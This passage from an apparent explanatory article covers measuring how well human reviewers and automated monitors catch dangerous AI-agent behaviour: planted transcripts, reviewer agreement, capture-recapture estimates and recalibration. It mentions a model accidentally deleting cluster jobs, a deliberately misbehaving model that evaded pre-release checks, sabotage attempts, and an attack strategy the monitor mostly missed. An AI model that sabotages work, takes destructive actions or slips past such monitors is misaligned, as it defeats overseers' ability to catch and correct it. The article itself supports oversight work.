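Anthropic ran a small test of this kind. It inserted five transcripts from an internal exercise into a day of ordinary traffic, and the second stage, which discards 95% of the monitor's flags, passed on four of them. With so few cases, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 28% to over 99%. Even 40 catches out of 50 would leave a range from about two thirds to nine tenths, so a team needs dozens of planted cases to detect smaller changes in the rate. The test didn't measure whether the researchers who received the four transcripts would have recognized the danger.

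The result depends heavily on what the team plants. Anthropic's current monitor flagged 14 of 15 attacks written by a model, but almost none that used the best strategy METR's tester devised. An average over both kinds would mostly reflect how many of each Anthropic included. A team should report results for each kind separately, and should plant honest mistakes, such as deleting the wrong branches, as well as attacks.

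Real incidents can reveal gaps in the planted cases. Twice, Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of jobs from a computing cluster. The monitor flagged both incidents, but neither reached a person through the monitoring system, probably because the second stage concentrates on the most catastrophic risks. Anthropic says it would have wanted to see them. It also says it regularly changes the second stage's filters without checking how many real dangers they discard. Rerunning a fixed set of planted transcripts after every change would take little human time, since every step before human review is automated. The team would need to add new cases now and then, or it might tune the filters to pass the test.

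### Having two people read the same flag

A second reviewer can find real dangers in flags that the first reviewer closed. According to the table, 100 closed flags from the strict queue contain about 1.5 real dangers, so even a small daily sample would soon show whether reviewers are closing too much. The second reviewer shouldn't know what the first decided, so the sample should include escalated flags as well as closed ones. Otherwise the second reviewer would know that every flag had been closed.

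The simplest measure of agreement is the share of flags on which two reviewers give the same verdict, but this looks high whenever most flags are harmless. Suppose each of two reviewers escalates 70 of the same 1,000 flags, and 40 of these are the same ones. They agree on 94% of the flags. But two people who each escalated 7% at random would agree 87% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

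κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here it is only 0.54. Of the 100 flags that at least one reviewer escalated, they agreed on 40.

Low agreement between reviewers may mean that they are careless or that they have different ideas of what counts as dangerous. Discussing a few disagreements usually shows which it is. Clearer rules will help only if their ideas differ. High agreement doesn't prove that reviewers are right, since they may be making the same mistakes.

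Two readings can also give an estimate of the dangers that both people missed. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count fish in a lake. Suppose each reviewer finds 50 real dangers and 40 of them are the same. The second reviewer found 80% of what the first found, so the second reviewer's 50 are probably about 80% of the total:

total ≈ 50 × 50 / 40 ≈ 63

Together they found 60, so they probably missed about three.

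The method assumes that the two reviewers' mistakes are unrelated. When they aren't, the estimate can be too low, as Anthropic's study of paid testers shows. Of 1,053 dangerous commands, the automated check blocked 937, the testers blocked 143, and both blocked 137. From those last three numbers, the method would estimate 978 dangerous commands, with 35 missed by both, but both had actually missed 110. Some dangerous commands look harmless to both reviewers, so a team should treat such an estimate as a minimum.

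OpenAI has said that its monitor flags every transcript that employees independently report. If those reports were representative of everything the monitor should catch, this would suggest that it misses nothing. GovAI objects that this means little if employees notice only the obvious cases.

### When should a team recalibrate?

A threshold may become unsuitable as the agents and reviewers change. The table lists measurements that can show when to reconsider it, with examples of what AI developers have published.

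| Measurement | Possible reasons for a change | Examples of published figures |
|---|---|---|
| Precision at each level of severity | Agents behave differently, the monitor has changed, or reviewers close more flags | OpenAI gives numbers of alerts by severity, and Anthropic gives detection by priority; neither figure is precision |
| Time per flag | Reviewers are rushing, or cases have become harder | None known |
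| Backlog | More flags or fewer reviewers | Anthropic's staff read about 50 transcripts a week; OpenAI gives a 30-minute target for serious cases |
| Detection of planted cases | The monitor, a filter or the reviewers have become worse | Anthropic gives results for several kinds of attack |
| Changes to the agent, its tools or its tasks | Old test results may no longer apply | Anthropic gives results before and after a change to one monitor |

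Precision is hard to interpret alone. If it falls while reviewers still catch the planted cases, the likely cause is a noisier monitor or fewer real dangers. If precision and the catch rate for planted cases both fall, and reviewers also spend less time on each flag, they have probably started closing flags out of habit, and lowering the threshold would make things worse.

Severity matters because common, minor flags can hide a change in rare, serious ones. In misuse tests that Zhang and colleagues ran at Anthropic, detection was 16 percentage points higher for high-priority cases than overall. A team that saw only the overall rate wouldn't notice if the high-priority rate fell toward it.

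GovAI recommends that companies publish the share of activity they monitor, the share of simulated attacks that reach a person, the share of those that reviewers escalate, and the delay between an attack and its detection. Anthropic's four out of five is a small example of the share that reaches a person. The share that reviewers escalate would be the most useful measure of alert fatigue, and a company could calculate it with planted cases it already has. OpenAI also audits its current internal traffic, which could reveal misses that its tests don't include.

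A new model or tool is a reason to recalibrate even if every measurement looks steady. Anthropic deliberately trained a model to misbehave in certain situations, and its usual pre-release checks didn't detect the problem. Those situations didn't arise in the company's internal work at the time, but Anthropic notes that a new tool could have created them. Anthropic's monitoring did detect the behavior when it occurred.

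Changing a monitor can unintentionally move its threshold. When Anthropic let one of its monitors reason before answering, the share of ordinary internal traffic it flagged rose from 0.3% to 1%. Nearly all of that traffic is presumably harmless, so the false positive rate roughly tripled. Detection rose from 81% to 87% on a set of dangerous transcripts that began with a long stretch of harmless text, and from 70% to 93% on a set of 69 sabotage attempts. On the first set, d′ went from 3.6 to 3.5, so lowering the old monitor's threshold would have worked about as well, but on the second, d′ improved from 3.3 to 3.8. A team that looked only at detection would have counted both results as progress, while its reviewers or filters would have had about three times as many flags to handle.
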